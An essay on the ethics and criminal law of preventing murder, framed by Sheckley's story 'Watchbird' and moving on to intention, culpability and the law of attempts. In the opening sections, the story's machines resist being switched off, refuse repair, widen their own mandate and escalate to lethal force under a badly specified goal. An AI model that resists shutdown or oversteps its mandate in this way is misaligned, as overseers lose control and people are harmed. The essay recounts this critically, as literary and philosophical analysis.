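# Machines That Judge Intent Before a Crime: The Ethics of Preventing Murder

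## What would a machine that stops murders have to decide?

The ethics of preventing murder concerns what anyone may do to a person who seems about to kill. It belongs partly to moral philosophy and partly to criminal law, and it draws on research into how well people, and lately machines, can work out what someone intends to do. A criminal court usually judges a killing after it has happened, when there is a death, a series of acts, and a defendant who can answer for them. Prevention has to start earlier and on weaker evidence, when the suspect can truthfully say that no killing has happened.

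In *Watchbird*, a short story in the February issue of *Galaxy Science Fiction*, Robert Sheckley (1953) imagined giving this work to a machine. The story is a satire and proves nothing about any real device, but Sheckley wrote out the machine's specification, so a reader can trace each later disaster to the instruction that led to it.

### The watchbird and its five conditions

In the story, scientists who study murderers find that people about to kill give off an unusual brain wave and that their glands behave oddly. The first detector the scientists build is too big to move, and smaller ones in police stations do little good because officers cannot reach the scene in time. So engineers put the detector into a flying machine, the watchbird, which patrols a city, picks up the signals and knocks the would-be killer down with an electric shock. Each watchbird passes what it learns to all the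 others, and no human monitors them.

Some murderers never give off the signals, however. A watchbird that relied on the signals alone would stop only an estimated 70 per cent of murders, and to reach the rest the designers add learning circuits, which let the machine search for further marks of murder by itself. Macintyre, the chief engineer at one of the seven companies that make watchbirds, explains to his employer, Gelsen, what the circuits contain:

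1. The machine's purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles or maltreats another, or stops its functions in some other way.
3. Most murderers show certain chemical and electrical changes, and the machine can detect them by these.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing the changes.
5. The machine can detect these by any data that bear on condition two.

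Condition two is extremely broad. It doesn't require intention, a human victim or a death, since maltreatment is enough, and it allows no justification. As long as the machines relied on brain waves, this breadth would have done little harm, because the signals picked out human killers in a particular bodily state. Conditions four and five remove that limit, so the machines must identify murder by the definition alone.

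The 70 per cent figure also covers only the murders that the machine would stop. A device could reach that figure while striking any number of people who would never have hurt anybody.

At a meeting, a government representative announces that the President, with the consent of Congress, will put watchbirds over every city and town. Gelsen says he fully supports a machine that stops murder, but he objects to the learning circuits because he sees a "moral danger" in letting a machine make decisions that belong to people. Another manufacturer answers that the watchbird will only reinforce what honest men have always decided. The representative grants that it is sad to hand a human problem to a machine, and sadder still to have one enforce the law. But he argues, and Gelsen unhappily agrees, that nothing else can stop a murderer before he strikes, and that holding the watchbird back "on philosophical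 grounds" would be unfair to the many innocent people whom murderers kill each year.

Gelsen gives in too quickly. He had not asked the government to choose between watchbirds and nothing. By the estimate in his earlier testimony, a watchbird without learning circuits stops about 70 per cent of murders, so his objection puts only the other 30 per cent of victims at risk. That could still be a great many deaths, and it may be enough to win the argument. But the representative counts every murder in favour of his case and ignores both the people the machine might hit by mistake and any harm in having a machine decide at all.

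### A panicking robber and a killer who feels nothing

In the first case Sheckley shows, a watchbird stops Dinelli, a small-time thief who is robbing a grocer at gunpoint. The grocer is bigger, and he keeps walking forward and threatening to break Dinelli's bones. Dinelli panics. He is halfway through a sentence that sounds as if he is about to shoot when the watchbird knocks him onto his back with a bolt of electricity. The gun goes off and smashes a display of breakfast food, and the grocer calls the police.

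Roger Greco is a hired killer. He leans against a building with a .45 in his pocket and waits for a man he does not know. He neither knows nor cares why somebody wants the man dead. The work doesn't excite or sicken him, so his glands and brain waves don't reveal his intent. The watchbird finds him through conditions four and five, by extrapolating from data the network has shared. When the victim steps outside and Greco takes aim, the machine knocks him down. He gets up and it knocks him down again. He is trying to aim from the ground when the next blow kills him. The victim walks to his car without noticing anything.

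Sheckley never explains what the extrapolation rests on, which would be the hard part. But the two cases show that bodily signs are a poor guide to intention. Dinelli is highly agitated, but he came to rob, and if he meant to kill at all, he had meant to for about a second. Greco shows no agitation, but he has a plan, a weapon and a place to stand. If intention is a commitment to bring something about, Greco has much more of it. A real detector of agitation would tend to miss men like him, and would presumably react to many people who are furious or terrified but have no plan to hurt anyone.

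The machine also treats the two men very differently, because the force it uses depends on whether the attacker persists. Dinelli stays down after one shock. Greco dies because he keeps trying, and the watchbird must protect the victim regardless of the harm to the attacker. Many people would say Greco deserves more blame than Dinelli, and they may well be right, but none of the five conditions lets the machine take blame into account.

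Dinelli's gun went off as the bolt struck him, so nobody can tell whether he would have fired otherwise.

### How the definition of murder spreads

At first, violent crime halves, then halves again, and Gelsen is ready to admit that he was wrong. Then a watchbird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker, and Gelsen tells the meat packers to mechanise. Another watchbird gets into a prison and stops an execution, throwing the warden to the floor as he reaches for the switch, while a guard shouts that this is not murder. Others stop a farmer who is whipping his horse, a hunter with a deer in his sights, and a fisherman whose family is starving. One stops an old man's heart with a mild shock meant to save a fly.

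The watchbirds next broaden the term "living organism". When one of the companies switches off some of its watchbirds, the rest correlate the data and class themselves as living organisms, since they carry on most of the functions of one and nobody has told them otherwise. They then resist anyone who tries to turn them off, and they stop coming in for repair. A surgeon has to watch his patient die because a watchbird will not let him cut. A tired driver cannot switch off his engine because the watchbirds count his car as alive, since it is made of metal and runs, as they do. Eventually they also count bacteria, crops and the Earth itself, and farmers may no longer plough.

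Most of these cases follow from condition two exactly as the engineers wrote it, not from the learning circuits that Gelsen had objected to before the watchbirds went into service. A steer and a condemned man are both living organisms, and a surgeon does break living tissue. Learning widened what the watchbirds counted as alive, the one thing condition two had left open. Macintyre more or less works this out himself. He tells Gelsen that nobody had qualified the conditions because everyone had assumed the watchbirds would think as people do.

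The wider definition of murder also distorts the machines' measure of success. As more kinds of act count as murder, murder appears to be soaring, and the watchbirds take this as proof that stunning has failed. Their original directives allowed them to kill a murderer if all other means failed, so they begin to give lethal shocks. Meanwhile, homicide in the ordinary sense rises by 50 per cent because the machines are busy protecting cars and attacking spiders. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), illustrates the general worry with a war game. If the rules for victory do not match what a country actually wants, a machine that plays by them may well win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about.

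The watchbirds do not respond when cattle starve in their pens, harvests fail and famine begins, because their circuits cover only acts, and allowing starvation is an omission. *Killing and letting die* (Encyclopedia of Ethics, 2001) describes this distinction as common sense. It notes that people who give nothing to famine relief allow others to die, and may feel somewhat guilty, but do not think of themselves as murderers.

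The philosopher James Rachels attacked the distinction with two cases, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and does not save him. Rachels invites readers to agree that Smith behaves no worse than Jones. A watchbird would strike Smith. It might also strike Jones as he walked to the bathroom planning to kill the boy, but it would leave him alone while he watched the boy die.

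The watchbirds cause the famine in the story by knocking down the people who grow and catch the food, so it is hardly an omission on their part. The old man with the fly died of a watchbird's shock, though the review site SFF Remembrance counts the risk to people with weak hearts as another example of the machines killing by omission. His death was a side effect of an act, and the five conditions contain no instruction to look for side effects.

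As complaints pile up, Macintyre says they should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen answers that they would first have to know what murder is and why it is murder, and that if they knew that, they would not need the watchbirds. Macintyre thinks somebody only has to tell the machines that some things look like murder but are not, and he believes he can design a restricting circuit.

The first half of Gelsen's remark seems right. Calling a killing murder means judging that nothing justified it, so a full list of exceptions would amount to a moral theory of killing, and people disagree about what belongs on the list. The reviewer at SFF Remembrance is pleased when a watchbird saves the man in the electric chair but displeased when one stops the surgeon. Supporters of the death penalty would want the circuit to allow both the execution and the surgery. Data about brain waves can't settle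 that dispute, and an engineer who writes an exception for executions takes a side in it.

The second half of Gelsen's remark goes too far, at least if he means it literally. Greco knows what murder is. A society with a perfect definition would still contain people like him, and it might still want something fast enough to stop them before they kill. But Gelsen is right that people have to settle the definition before they build the machine, because the machine cannot arrive at one by extrapolating.

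In the story, Washington orders a temporary shutdown of the watchbirds, but no one can carry it out because they operate without central control. Gelsen proposes letting them wear out, which would take six months to a year, and after that using machines but never as judges. The government instead builds Hawks, stronger machines that have their own learning circuits and are made only to kill watchbirds. The Hawks do this well, but in the last lines one of them has just discovered that there are other kinds of living organism to kill.

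Readers disagree about what Sheckley's story warns against. Boing Boing's *Robert Sheckley nailed the problem with drones in 1953* (2013) quoted the representative's reply to Gelsen and applied it to drones. A commenter objected that the trouble with drones is more prosaic, because nobody can be sure that an armed autonomous machine will always do what it should. The commenter distinguished this from the complaint that machines would infantilise people by dispensing lethal justice perfectly. The commenter is right that these are separate complaints, and Sheckley combines them. Gelsen objects before any watchbird has gone wrong, and his objection would apply even to one that never did. But the watchbirds then go wrong in so many ways that the story never tests his objection against a machine that works. Judging how much of it would remain requires examining separately each thing a working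 watchbird does.

### Six decisions in one shock

When a watchbird knocks a man down, it acts on an answer to each of six questions, whether or not any engineer noticed supplying one:

1. What counts as murder?
2. What does this person intend?
3. Will he go through with it?
4. Is he culpable?
5. What may anyone do to him?
6. On whose authority?

The first is the question that Gelsen and Macintyre could not answer. Criminal law's answer requires a particular state of mind as well as a death, and any machine would need that answer or another one. The other five questions require defining some terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech.

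**Intention** is a commitment to bring something about. A man may wish his brother dead for years, and even enjoy imagining it, without ever intending to kill him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account, in which even a person's strongest desire is not enough to make an intention. Someone who intends to do something has settled on doing it. The intention controls what they do, they tend not to reconsider it, and they start reasoning about how to achieve it.

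Intending a result also differs from foreseeing it. The same entry describes a worker who is paid to pump water into a house's cistern, learns that the water is poisoned, and keeps pumping. He does not aim to kill anyone, but according to the entry, he still poisons the household intentionally, as a foreseen consequence of something he intends. A machine that checked only for the aim of killing would not stop him.

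**Prediction** is a judgement about what will happen, and it need not involve intention. A bank can predict that a borrower will default without supposing that he means to. People can also intend things they never do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates preparing to do something from beginning to do it, and someone who means to bake may buy the ingredients a week before lighting the oven, or never bake at all. Many philosophers think that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it, partly because "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd, but people are often wrong about what they will do. Greco's intention could not be firmer, and his gun might still have jammed. So a machine that read minds perfectly could answer the second question but would still have to guess at the third.

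**Culpability** is the degree to which a person deserves blame, given what they did, what they had in mind, and any justification or excuse. It does not depend on intention alone. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* notes that moral evaluation mainly concerns intentional acts, but gives the example of a drunk driver who accidentally kills someone and is rightly blamed, though he intended no harm. The surgeon in the story fully intends to cut a living person open and deserves no blame for it. Dinelli's case is harder. He is certainly culpable for the robbery, but whether a second of panic with a finger on the trigger makes him culpable for anything like murder depends on how much an unfinished intention should count. Measuring his glands or predicting his next move cannot settle that question.

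**Prevention** means stopping a harm, and it doesn't require a finding of blame. Someone who takes the car keys from a drunken friend prevents an accident without accusing the friend of a serious wrong. The methods range from offering help to using lethal force, and the case for using any of them on Dinelli rests on the danger to the grocer.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) describes **punishment** as something that a person or body claiming the authority to do so imposes on a supposed offender for a supposed crime, intending it to be both burdensome and condemning. Condemnation distinguishes a prison sentence for robbery from a parking ticket, which costs the driver money but need not express public censure. By this description, the shock that fells Dinelli is not punishment, because its only purpose is to stop the shot. The courts will punish him afterwards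 for the robbery.

In the story, one policeman asks how anyone can call these things crimes if the watchbirds stop them before they happen, and another, Celtrics, asks whether that means no one arrests the man. Their captain admits that he does not know how the authorities will work that out. In Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report", the authorities have settled the question by locking people up for murders that have not taken place. The boundary between prevention and punishment is less clear than the definitions suggest. Locking a person up so that he cannot offend is a standard aim of penal systems, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records a dispute over whether that aim is punitive. The watchbirds gradually cross that boundary too. By the end, people avoid whatever the machines react to because they fear the shock, and Sheckley describes the machines as lightning that "punished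 your intentions".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* explains authority as a right to issue commands and possibly to enforce them. Being right about the facts does not confer that right. The encyclopedia's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes two senses of the word. A doctor's diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something, while a legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a reason to do something. That reason depends on who set the limit, so it applies even to a driver who would have picked 60. A watchbird that never made a mistake would be an authority in the doctor's sense, but Gelsen objects that this would not make it an authority in the legislature's sense. The representative's reply about innocent victims does not address that objection.

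The same entry also distinguishes the liberty to use force from the power to impose duties on other people. A bystander who knocks the gun from Dinelli's hand is surely justified, but acquires no right to give Dinelli orders afterward. The watchbirds start with a stronger claim to authority than a bystander, because an elected government sent them out to stop murders, though that mandate never included protecting potatoes. Once Washington has ordered the shutdown, people comply with the watchbirds because it is dangerous not to. The watchbirds then lack even what philosophers call *de facto* authority, which exists where people generally obey because many of them believe that the ruler has a right to rule.

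## When does an intention to kill make someone culpable?

Sheckley's engineers gave the watchbird a definition of murder that, unlike the criminal law's, mentions no state of mind and allows no exceptions. In England, where judges rather than Parliament developed the legal definition, a person commits murder by unlawfully killing another human being while intending to kill or to cause grievous bodily harm, which means really serious injury. Murder therefore requires both conduct that causes a death and *mens rea*, the state of mind needed for an offence. The word "unlawfully" excludes killings that the law treats as justified, and a person who kills without justification may still have an excuse.

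### What an intention to kill leaves out

In England and Wales, an intention to cause grievous bodily harm is enough for murder, but attempted murder requires an intention to kill, according to a 2009 report on attempts by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform there (available on the legal archive BAILII). A man who attacks someone with an iron bar, intending only to break their legs, is guilty of murder if the victim dies of the injuries, but not even of attempted murder if the victim survives. A machine that detected only intentions to kill would not flag him in either case.

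Some people who foresee a death without aiming at it are guilty too. The Law Commission gives the example of someone who plants a bomb on an aeroplane to collect the insurance, knowing the passengers are almost certain to die. A jury may infer that he intended their deaths, and the Commission thinks it would be quite wrong for him to escape conviction for attempted murder because the bomb failed to go off. Strictly, he foresees the deaths rather than intending them, but it is hard to see why that makes him much less blameworthy.

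Self-defence is a bigger problem for a machine, because the innocent party may intend to kill. Suppose a woman hears a window break at night and meets a stranger on her stairs with an axe. He decides to kill her because she has seen his face, and she decides to stab him to death because she thinks nothing less will stop him. Their intentions are equally firm, so a machine that detected only the intention to kill would give the same reading for both. To tell them apart, it would also need information about who attacked whom, what each of them believes, and whether she has a safer way out. English courts judge a defender's force by the circumstances as she honestly believed them to be, so the woman might have a defence even if she had mistaken a firefighter for an attacker.

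The earlier a machine assesses someone's intention to kill, the less information it has about whether the killing would be lawful. For example, a woman whose former husband has threatened her may buy a gun and resolve to shoot him if he breaks in. She may be planning a lawful killing, but whether it would be lawful depends on what he does at the door.

A justified killer did nothing wrong, while an excused killer did wrong but does not deserve the blame. Under the M'Naghten rules, which English judges laid down in 1843, a defendant is excused as legally insane if a disease of the mind kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. A man who strangles his brother believing him to be a demon may well meet this test. Anyone nearby should still stop him, even though he does not deserve blame.

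Culpability is harder to judge when someone intends to kill under duress. Suppose gunmen seize a man's children and order him to kill his neighbour. English courts do not accept duress as a defence to murder or attempted murder, as the House of Lords ruled in *R v Howe* (1987) and *R v Gotts* (1992). The Model Penal Code, a draft that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many American states have drawn on, allows the defence even for murder, so a jury could acquit the father if a person of reasonable firmness would have given in. His state of mind is the same under both systems, so his legal guilt can't fully measure his culpability.

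### Why intention alone is not a crime

In August 2008 Liam Mason went to his Land Rover, intending to drive home. He was at nearly twice the legal alcohol limit. As he opened the door, a man with a knife demanded the keys and drove the car away. Mason reported the robbery, an officer smelled alcohol on him, and when interviewed he admitted that he had been about to drive. A judge in Liverpool convicted him of attempting to drive with excess alcohol, reasoning that only the robbery had stopped him from driving.

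In *Mason v DPP*, the High Court quashed the conviction. Mr Justice Nicol accepted that Mason had the necessary mens rea, but said that this did not make him guilty without enough conduct. He held that a person does not embark on driving until he does something that is part of putting the car in motion, such as starting the engine.

It is difficult to think of a better candidate for punishing an intention. Mason admitted his, and he would almost certainly have carried it out. A machine that read his mind at the kerb would have learned nothing that he did not later tell the police. (He was in fact guilty of a lesser offence, being in charge of a vehicle while over the limit, but the prosecution had already dropped it.)

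The law requires conduct partly because courts cannot observe intentions directly. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, quotes a trial judge who told a jury that they could not take the top off a man's head and look inside, so they had to work from what he did and said, and from the circumstances. If this were the only reason for requiring conduct, a reliable mind-reading machine would remove it.

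There are other reasons not to punish intention alone, and they would apply even if a machine could detect it reliably. People change their minds. Someone who decides on Monday to kill his business partner may abandon the plan by Wednesday without harming anyone. A law that punished the decision itself would convict him along with people who would have gone through with it. It would also require the state to inspect everyone's private thoughts, and a better machine would make that intrusion worse.

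The resolve is still culpable. Most people would think much worse of a colleague on learning that he had firmly decided to murder his wife, even if he had not yet acted on the decision. They would be right to, but it doesn't follow that the state may punish him.

A person can also be punished for trying to kill someone who survives. Ireland's Law Reform Commission, in its *Consultation Paper on Inchoate Offences*, gives two reasons for punishing attempts. Someone who tries to shoot a person dead is no less blameworthy for being a bad shot, and such offences allow the authorities to prosecute people they catch working towards a crime. The first reason is persuasive, but it applies to someone who has already fired. Ashton contrasts a "myopic assassin", who shoots and misses, with a "lethargic assassin", who is caught while still aiming. Most of the difficulty in the law of attempts concerns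 cases like the second.

### Where preparation becomes an attempt

The narrowest test is whether the defendant has done the last act that depended on him. English judges put it forward in *R v Eagleton* in 1855. The test is clear and gives a would-be killer every chance to stop, but under it the police must wait for the shot. It also works badly for slow crimes. A poisoner who plans ten small doses has not done his last act until the tenth, though in *R v White* (1910) the English judges readily treated the first dose of such a series as attempted murder.

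A looser American test requires the defendant to have come dangerously close to success. In *People v Rizzo* (1927), four men, two of them armed, drove around New York looking for a man carrying a payroll, and the police arrested them before they found him. New York's highest court overturned the attempted robbery conviction of Rizzo, one of the four, because the gang had never come near anyone to rob. Under this test, a would-be killer's guilt can depend on chance, such as whether his intended victim stayed late at work.

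The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step" towards the crime, rather than closeness to it, and the step must strongly corroborate the defendant's purpose. The test depends on how much he has already done and how clearly it shows his purpose, rather than on how much remains to be done. The Code lists conduct that can qualify, including lying in wait, searching for the intended victim, and carrying materials for the crime near the place where he plans to commit it. The Rizzo gang could be guilty under this test, although a jury can still decide that a step was too small.

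In England, a person is guilty of an attempt under the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* if, with intent to commit an offence, he does an act "more than merely preparatory" to it. The maximum sentence for attempted murder is life imprisonment. In *R v Gullefer*, Lord Lane read "more than merely preparatory" as a midway course, with an attempt beginning when the defendant "embarks on the crime proper". The defendant had run out in front of racing greyhounds, hoping to have the race declared void and recover his losing stake. Lord Lane thought he had not yet embarked on theft from the bookmaker because he had not asked for the money.

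*Regina v Campbell* shows how late an intended crime can become a criminal attempt. Police had seen Campbell lurking near a post office in a crash helmet and sunglasses. He came back with an imitation gun and a threatening note for the cashier, and they arrested him within a yard of the door. He admitted that he had meant to rob the post office, but the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had neither gone in nor made any hostile move towards a cashier. Lord Justice Watkins said that someone who has not reached the place where he could carry out the offence is extremely unlikely to have attempted it.

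LawTeacher's *R v Geddes* (2018) describes how staff at a school found Gary Geddes, a 29-year-old man with no connection to it, in the toilets. As he left, he threw away a rucksack containing a knife, rope and masking tape. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment, but the Court of Appeal, under Lord Bingham, quashed the conviction. LCCSA's *R v GARY WILLIAM GEDDES (1996)* (1996), a digest by a London solicitors' association, records that the rucksack and the trespass were not enough evidence. The judges had little doubt about what Geddes intended, but because he had never approached or spoken to a pupil, they considered that he had prepared for the crime without yet trying to commit it.

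Many people find this result shocking, and the Law Commission more or less agrees. Its report treats *Geddes* as an aberration and points to many cases where courts have read the Act more broadly. For example, according to LCCSA's summary of *Moore v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2010), the Divisional Court said that conduct counts if common sense would regard it as part of carrying out the plan. The Commission once proposed splitting the offence into a narrow crime of attempt and a new crime of "criminal preparation", so that a man lying in wait would have a more accurate label than "attempter". Judges, prosecutors and barristers mostly opposed the idea, and the Commission dropped it.

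*R v Jones* (1990) concerned an actual plan to kill. According to Exam Papers Practice, a student handout, buying, shortening and loading the gun were all preparatory, but the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction for attempted murder because Jones then pointed the gun at his victim. LCCSA (1990) describes the issue as whether pointing a loaded shotgun is enough if the defendant has neither released the safety catch nor put a finger on the trigger. The safety catch was on, so Jones would have been acquitted under the last-act test.

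The Law Commission suggests that courts may, knowingly or not, draw the line earlier when the intended offence is more serious. A Canadian case fits that suggestion, though one case from another country under another statute is weak evidence. In an appeal published by the Courts of Nova Scotia, security staff had disarmed a Mr Mantley before he could reach Ms Mantley's room. He was no nearer to his victim than Campbell was to the cashier, but the appeal judge left his conviction for attempted murder in place.

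Under England's *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, guilt depends on what the defendant believed rather than on how dangerous he was. He can be convicted even if the crime was impossible, and his intention is judged by the facts as he believed them. A man who pulls the trigger intending to kill is guilty of attempted murder even if he wrongly believes the gun is loaded. A machine that predicted deaths perfectly would not flag him, because nobody was going to die.

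### How much should clear evidence of intention count?

New Zealand courts have changed their view on whether a clear intention to commit a crime can make up for having done less towards it, as Briggs (2018) describes in *Criminal Attempts*, a lecture at the University of Otago. In *R v Wilcox* (1982), police stopped a car of would-be robbers, with balaclavas and loaded air rifles, a mile from the post office they were heading for. The Court of Appeal considered intention separately from conduct and held that several acts of mere preparation do not add up to an attempt. Under that rule, a later judge reluctantly found that a group of would-be kidnappers were merely preparing, although they had dug an underground bunker for their victim and were a few hundred metres from his house.

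In *R v Harpur* (2010) the court abandoned the separation between intention and conduct. Harpur had sent explicit messages about abusing children and was waiting at a meeting place where he believed a woman was bringing two children. The court looked at his conduct as a whole and held that strong evidence of intention could help show how far his acts had gone. The Supreme Court took the same approach in *Johnston v R*. A father had caught Johnston in the family's back garden early one evening, a few metres from the outbuilding where his 16-year-old daughter slept at night. Johnston said he had come to steal. The prosecution answered with his earlier convictions for sexual violation and his conversations with acquaintances about teenage girls.

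The court's reasoning is sensible up to a point, because a step towards a building looks different once you know what the person plans to do there. The court also set a limit: clear intention does not turn a merely preparatory act into an attempt (Oxford University Press, 2018). But Briggs asks whether the approach lets courts require less conduct whenever the evidence of intention is strong. If it does, a machine's reading of a suspect's mind would count twice, first as proof of intention and then as a reason to require less conduct. Johnston's case suggests a further danger, because the evidence of his intention came largely from his past.

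### Changing one's mind, and conditional intentions

Under the Model Penal Code, someone who has taken a substantial step can escape liability for attempt by giving up his purpose completely and voluntarily. Stopping because a police car has appeared is not voluntary, and postponing the crime or choosing another victim does not count as giving it up. English law has no such defence. Once the act is more than merely preparatory, the offence of attempt is complete, and a later change of heart can only reduce the sentence.

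One practical argument for the defence is that it gives a man holding a gun another reason to put it down. Turning back may also show that he was never as committed as he seemed. The argument against the defence is that a thief who returns the money is still a thief, because regret cannot undo a wrong. But that comparison assumes the man had already done wrong when he turned back, and the tests differ on whether he had. Intervening early also makes it impossible to know whether he would have turned back, as with Dinelli and the grocer.

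Many intentions to kill are conditional. The Law Commission describes a gunman who holds a gun to someone's head, meaning to fire only if the victim gives the wrong answer to a question about his religion or politics. It would be absurd to say that the gunman has no intention to kill until he hears the answer. English courts have nonetheless been inconsistent about conditional intentions. In *Husseyn* (1977), where a man had tampered with the door of a van containing a holdall, the Court of Appeal held that someone who means to steal only if he finds something worth stealing has no present intention to steal. For conspiracy, the House of Lords has taken the opposite view, that robbers who plan to go ahead only "if the coast is clear" are still planning a robbery.

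In 2009, the Law Commission recommended that a conditional intention should also count for attempts. The government accepted its recommendations but will not implement them, according to the Commission's page for the *Conspiracy and Attempts* project. In the United States, Ashton recounts, a carjacker argued that he had lacked the required intention because he would have hurt the drivers only if they had refused to give up their keys. The Supreme Court rejected this argument.

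Some conditions affect whether an intention to kill is culpable. A woman who will shoot her former husband only if he comes through the door to attack her has a conditional intention to kill, and so does every soldier on guard duty. Under the Model Penal Code, a condition helps the defendant only if it removes the harm that the offence exists to prevent. A similar rule seems right for culpability in general. Intending to kill someone if he refuses to pay is murderous, but intending to kill him if he tries to kill you need not be. A machine would have to identify the condition and judge whether it affects culpability.

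### Offences that reach further back

Conspiracy, like attempt, is an offence that people can commit before anyone gets hurt. Under the definition that the *Criminal Attempts Act 1981* inserted into earlier legislation, two people are guilty of conspiracy once they agree on a course of conduct that will involve an offence if it goes as they intend. If they seriously agree over dinner to kill a third person, they are guilty before either makes any preparations. Someone who makes the same plan alone, with the same determination, has committed no crime. The usual defence of this difference is that partners hold one another to a plan, but that seems true of only some partners.

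In England, a person commits the offence of threatening to kill, which dates from 1861, by making such a threat without lawful excuse, intending the person who hears it to fear that the speaker means it. The speaker need not intend to kill, so the offence covers someone who is bluffing but not someone who quietly prepares to kill.

The offence of preparing terrorist acts covers conduct much earlier than an attempt. Under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, someone who intends to commit an act of terrorism is guilty if he engages in "any conduct" in preparation for it, such as buying a map, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. Since the conduct can be ordinary, nearly all of the guilt lies in the intention. The Act defines terrorism as serving a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, so a jealous husband who buys the same map to plan a murder does not commit this offence.

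It can also be a crime to possess a weapon with intent to endanger life, even if the weapon is still in a drawer at home. In 2008, a judge convicted Michael Stone of attempting to murder two people and of three counts of possessing explosives with intent to endanger life or seriously damage property (*The Queen v Michael Anthony Stone*, Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland, 2011).

Parliament has also narrowed criminal liability for intent. Until 1981, police in England could arrest a "suspected person" or "reputed thief" for loitering in a public place with intent to commit an offence. The *Criminal Attempts Act 1981*, which defined attempts, also abolished that offence. Such arrests had relied mainly on an officer's judgment of what a stranger intended, much as arrests prompted by a machine would rely on the machine's judgment.

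The academic lawyer J. Rogers wanted to make the early offences systematic. The Law Commission reports that he proposed a general crime of preparation, which would apply to anyone who had a "settled" intention to commit an offence and had done something that both contributed to the offence and corroborated the intention. The Commission rejected the proposal, partly because it was far broader than the Commission's own and needed a special definition of intention.

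### Three accounts of when blame begins

The tests determine when a court may convict, not when a person begins to deserve blame for the killing he has in mind. Some philosophers of law think the tests allow courts to convict people who do not yet deserve blame.

In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler Ferzan argue that people are culpable for choosing to impose risks on others for bad reasons. On their account, someone who intends to kill imposes that risk only when he unleashes something he believes he can no longer control by changing his mind. Until then he can reconsider, so nobody can say he has already made the culpable choice. Pulling the trigger unleashes the risk, but buying the gun, travelling to the victim, waiting and aiming do not. They also hold that the result of the shot doesn't affect blame, so someone who tries to kill and misses is as blameworthy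 as someone who succeeds.

If the police grab a gunman's arm as his finger tightens on the trigger, Alexander and Ferzan have to hold that he is not yet culpable for any attempt to kill. To most people, that sounds like a reason to reject their theory. They can reasonably reply that he may well be culpable for other things, such as terrifying the victim or risking an accidental shot. Their theory also allows the police to stop him, since stopping a person need not involve blaming him. It only rules out blaming him for a shot that he might still have decided not to take. Even so, this seems to underrate what he has done, because he has deliberately made another person's life depend on his next decision.

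Antony Duff's account in *Criminal Attempts* (1996) makes more sense of the aiming man. Duff sees crimes like murder as attacks, and an attack is something a person does to someone else. It can begin before the last act, but deciding to attack someone or getting equipped to do it is not yet an attack. Duff also argues that the state should treat its citizens as responsible people who may still listen to reason, and that convicting someone at the planning stage gives up on him too early.

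This argument about respect may also rule out convictions that Duff accepts. The man with the rifle to his shoulder can still listen to reason too, so if respect forbids convicting the planner, it is unclear why it permits convicting the gunman. Duff can answer that the gunman is convicted for what he has already done rather than for what he would have done next. Pointing a loaded gun at someone in order to kill her wrongs her, even if he would have lowered it a second later. That answer works for aiming, but it is much less clear that it works for a man in a parked car whose victim hasn't left the house. In that case, Duff's account leaves about as much room for argument as the English statute does.

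In *Attempts* (2010), Gideon Yaffe argues that if the state may punish people for doing something, it may also punish them for trying to do it, because trying already involves the commitment that makes the finished crime blameworthy. He holds that a person tries to kill when their intention commits them to everything the killing consists of and that commitment guides what they do. On this view, the law requires a significant act largely as evidence that the commitment exists and is guiding the person's conduct.

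If conduct matters mainly as evidence, however, better evidence could replace it, and a machine that detected commitments directly might allow the state to punish people who have done almost nothing. Yaffe can partly answer this worry, because on his account a commitment that guides no action is not yet trying. A man who only sits in his armchair and resolves to kill could not be punished. But a man who gets up and buys a rifle because of that resolve seems to be trying already, at least in a weak sense. At present, the law can decline to punish him because a purchase is little evidence that he will persist. A good enough machine would weaken that reason, so of these three accounts Yaffe's would permit the earliest punishment. Critics who already see some attempt convictions as punishment for crimes that have not happened would find this alarming.

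Duff's account seems the most plausible of the three for murder because it explains why aiming at someone is already a serious wrong while a shopping trip is not. But it is little help to a machine that has to judge cases between those two.

### One plan, step by step

Suppose Cole decides to kill his former business partner, Marsh. On Monday he writes out a plan. On Tuesday he buys a rifle. On Friday he loads it, drives sixty miles to Marsh's street, and waits in his parked car for two hours. When Marsh comes out of his front door, Cole aims. Cole has told nobody, he has no political motive, and nothing justifies or excuses him. The table gives the earliest step at which he would be guilty under each test, or culpable for the attempt under each philosophical account. Where the authorities leave the answer open, it gives the most likely one.

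| Test or account | Earliest step | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Last act | Firing | He still has to pull the trigger |
| Dangerous proximity | Aiming | While he waits, Marsh is indoors and may not come out |
| Substantial step | Travelling or waiting | Lying in wait is on the Code's list, and so is carrying materials for the crime near the scene |
| More than merely preparatory | Aiming, arguably waiting | *Jones* covers aiming; *Geddes* counts against waiting |
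| New Zealand's approach after *Harpur* | Waiting | He is lying in wait, and his written plan makes the intention clear |
| Possessing a firearm with intent to endanger life | Buying | English law punishes this separately from attempted murder |
| Conspiracy, threats to kill, terrorist preparation | Never | He has no partner, has threatened nobody and has no cause |
| Alexander and Ferzan | Firing | Until then he can still change his mind |
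| Duff | Aiming, possibly waiting | The attack on Marsh has begun |
| Yaffe | Buying, if the evidence is good enough | His commitment already guides what he does |

On Monday Cole is guilty of no crime, although his intention may already be as firm as it will be on Friday. Small changes to the story would greatly change his liability. If a friend had agreed on Monday to help him, both would be guilty of conspiracy that day. If Cole wanted Marsh dead for a political cause, buying the rifle would be terrorist preparation, and writing out the plan might be too. If the police stopped his car a few streets away, an English court that followed *Campbell* would probably acquit him of attempted murder, but he could still go to prison for the rifle.

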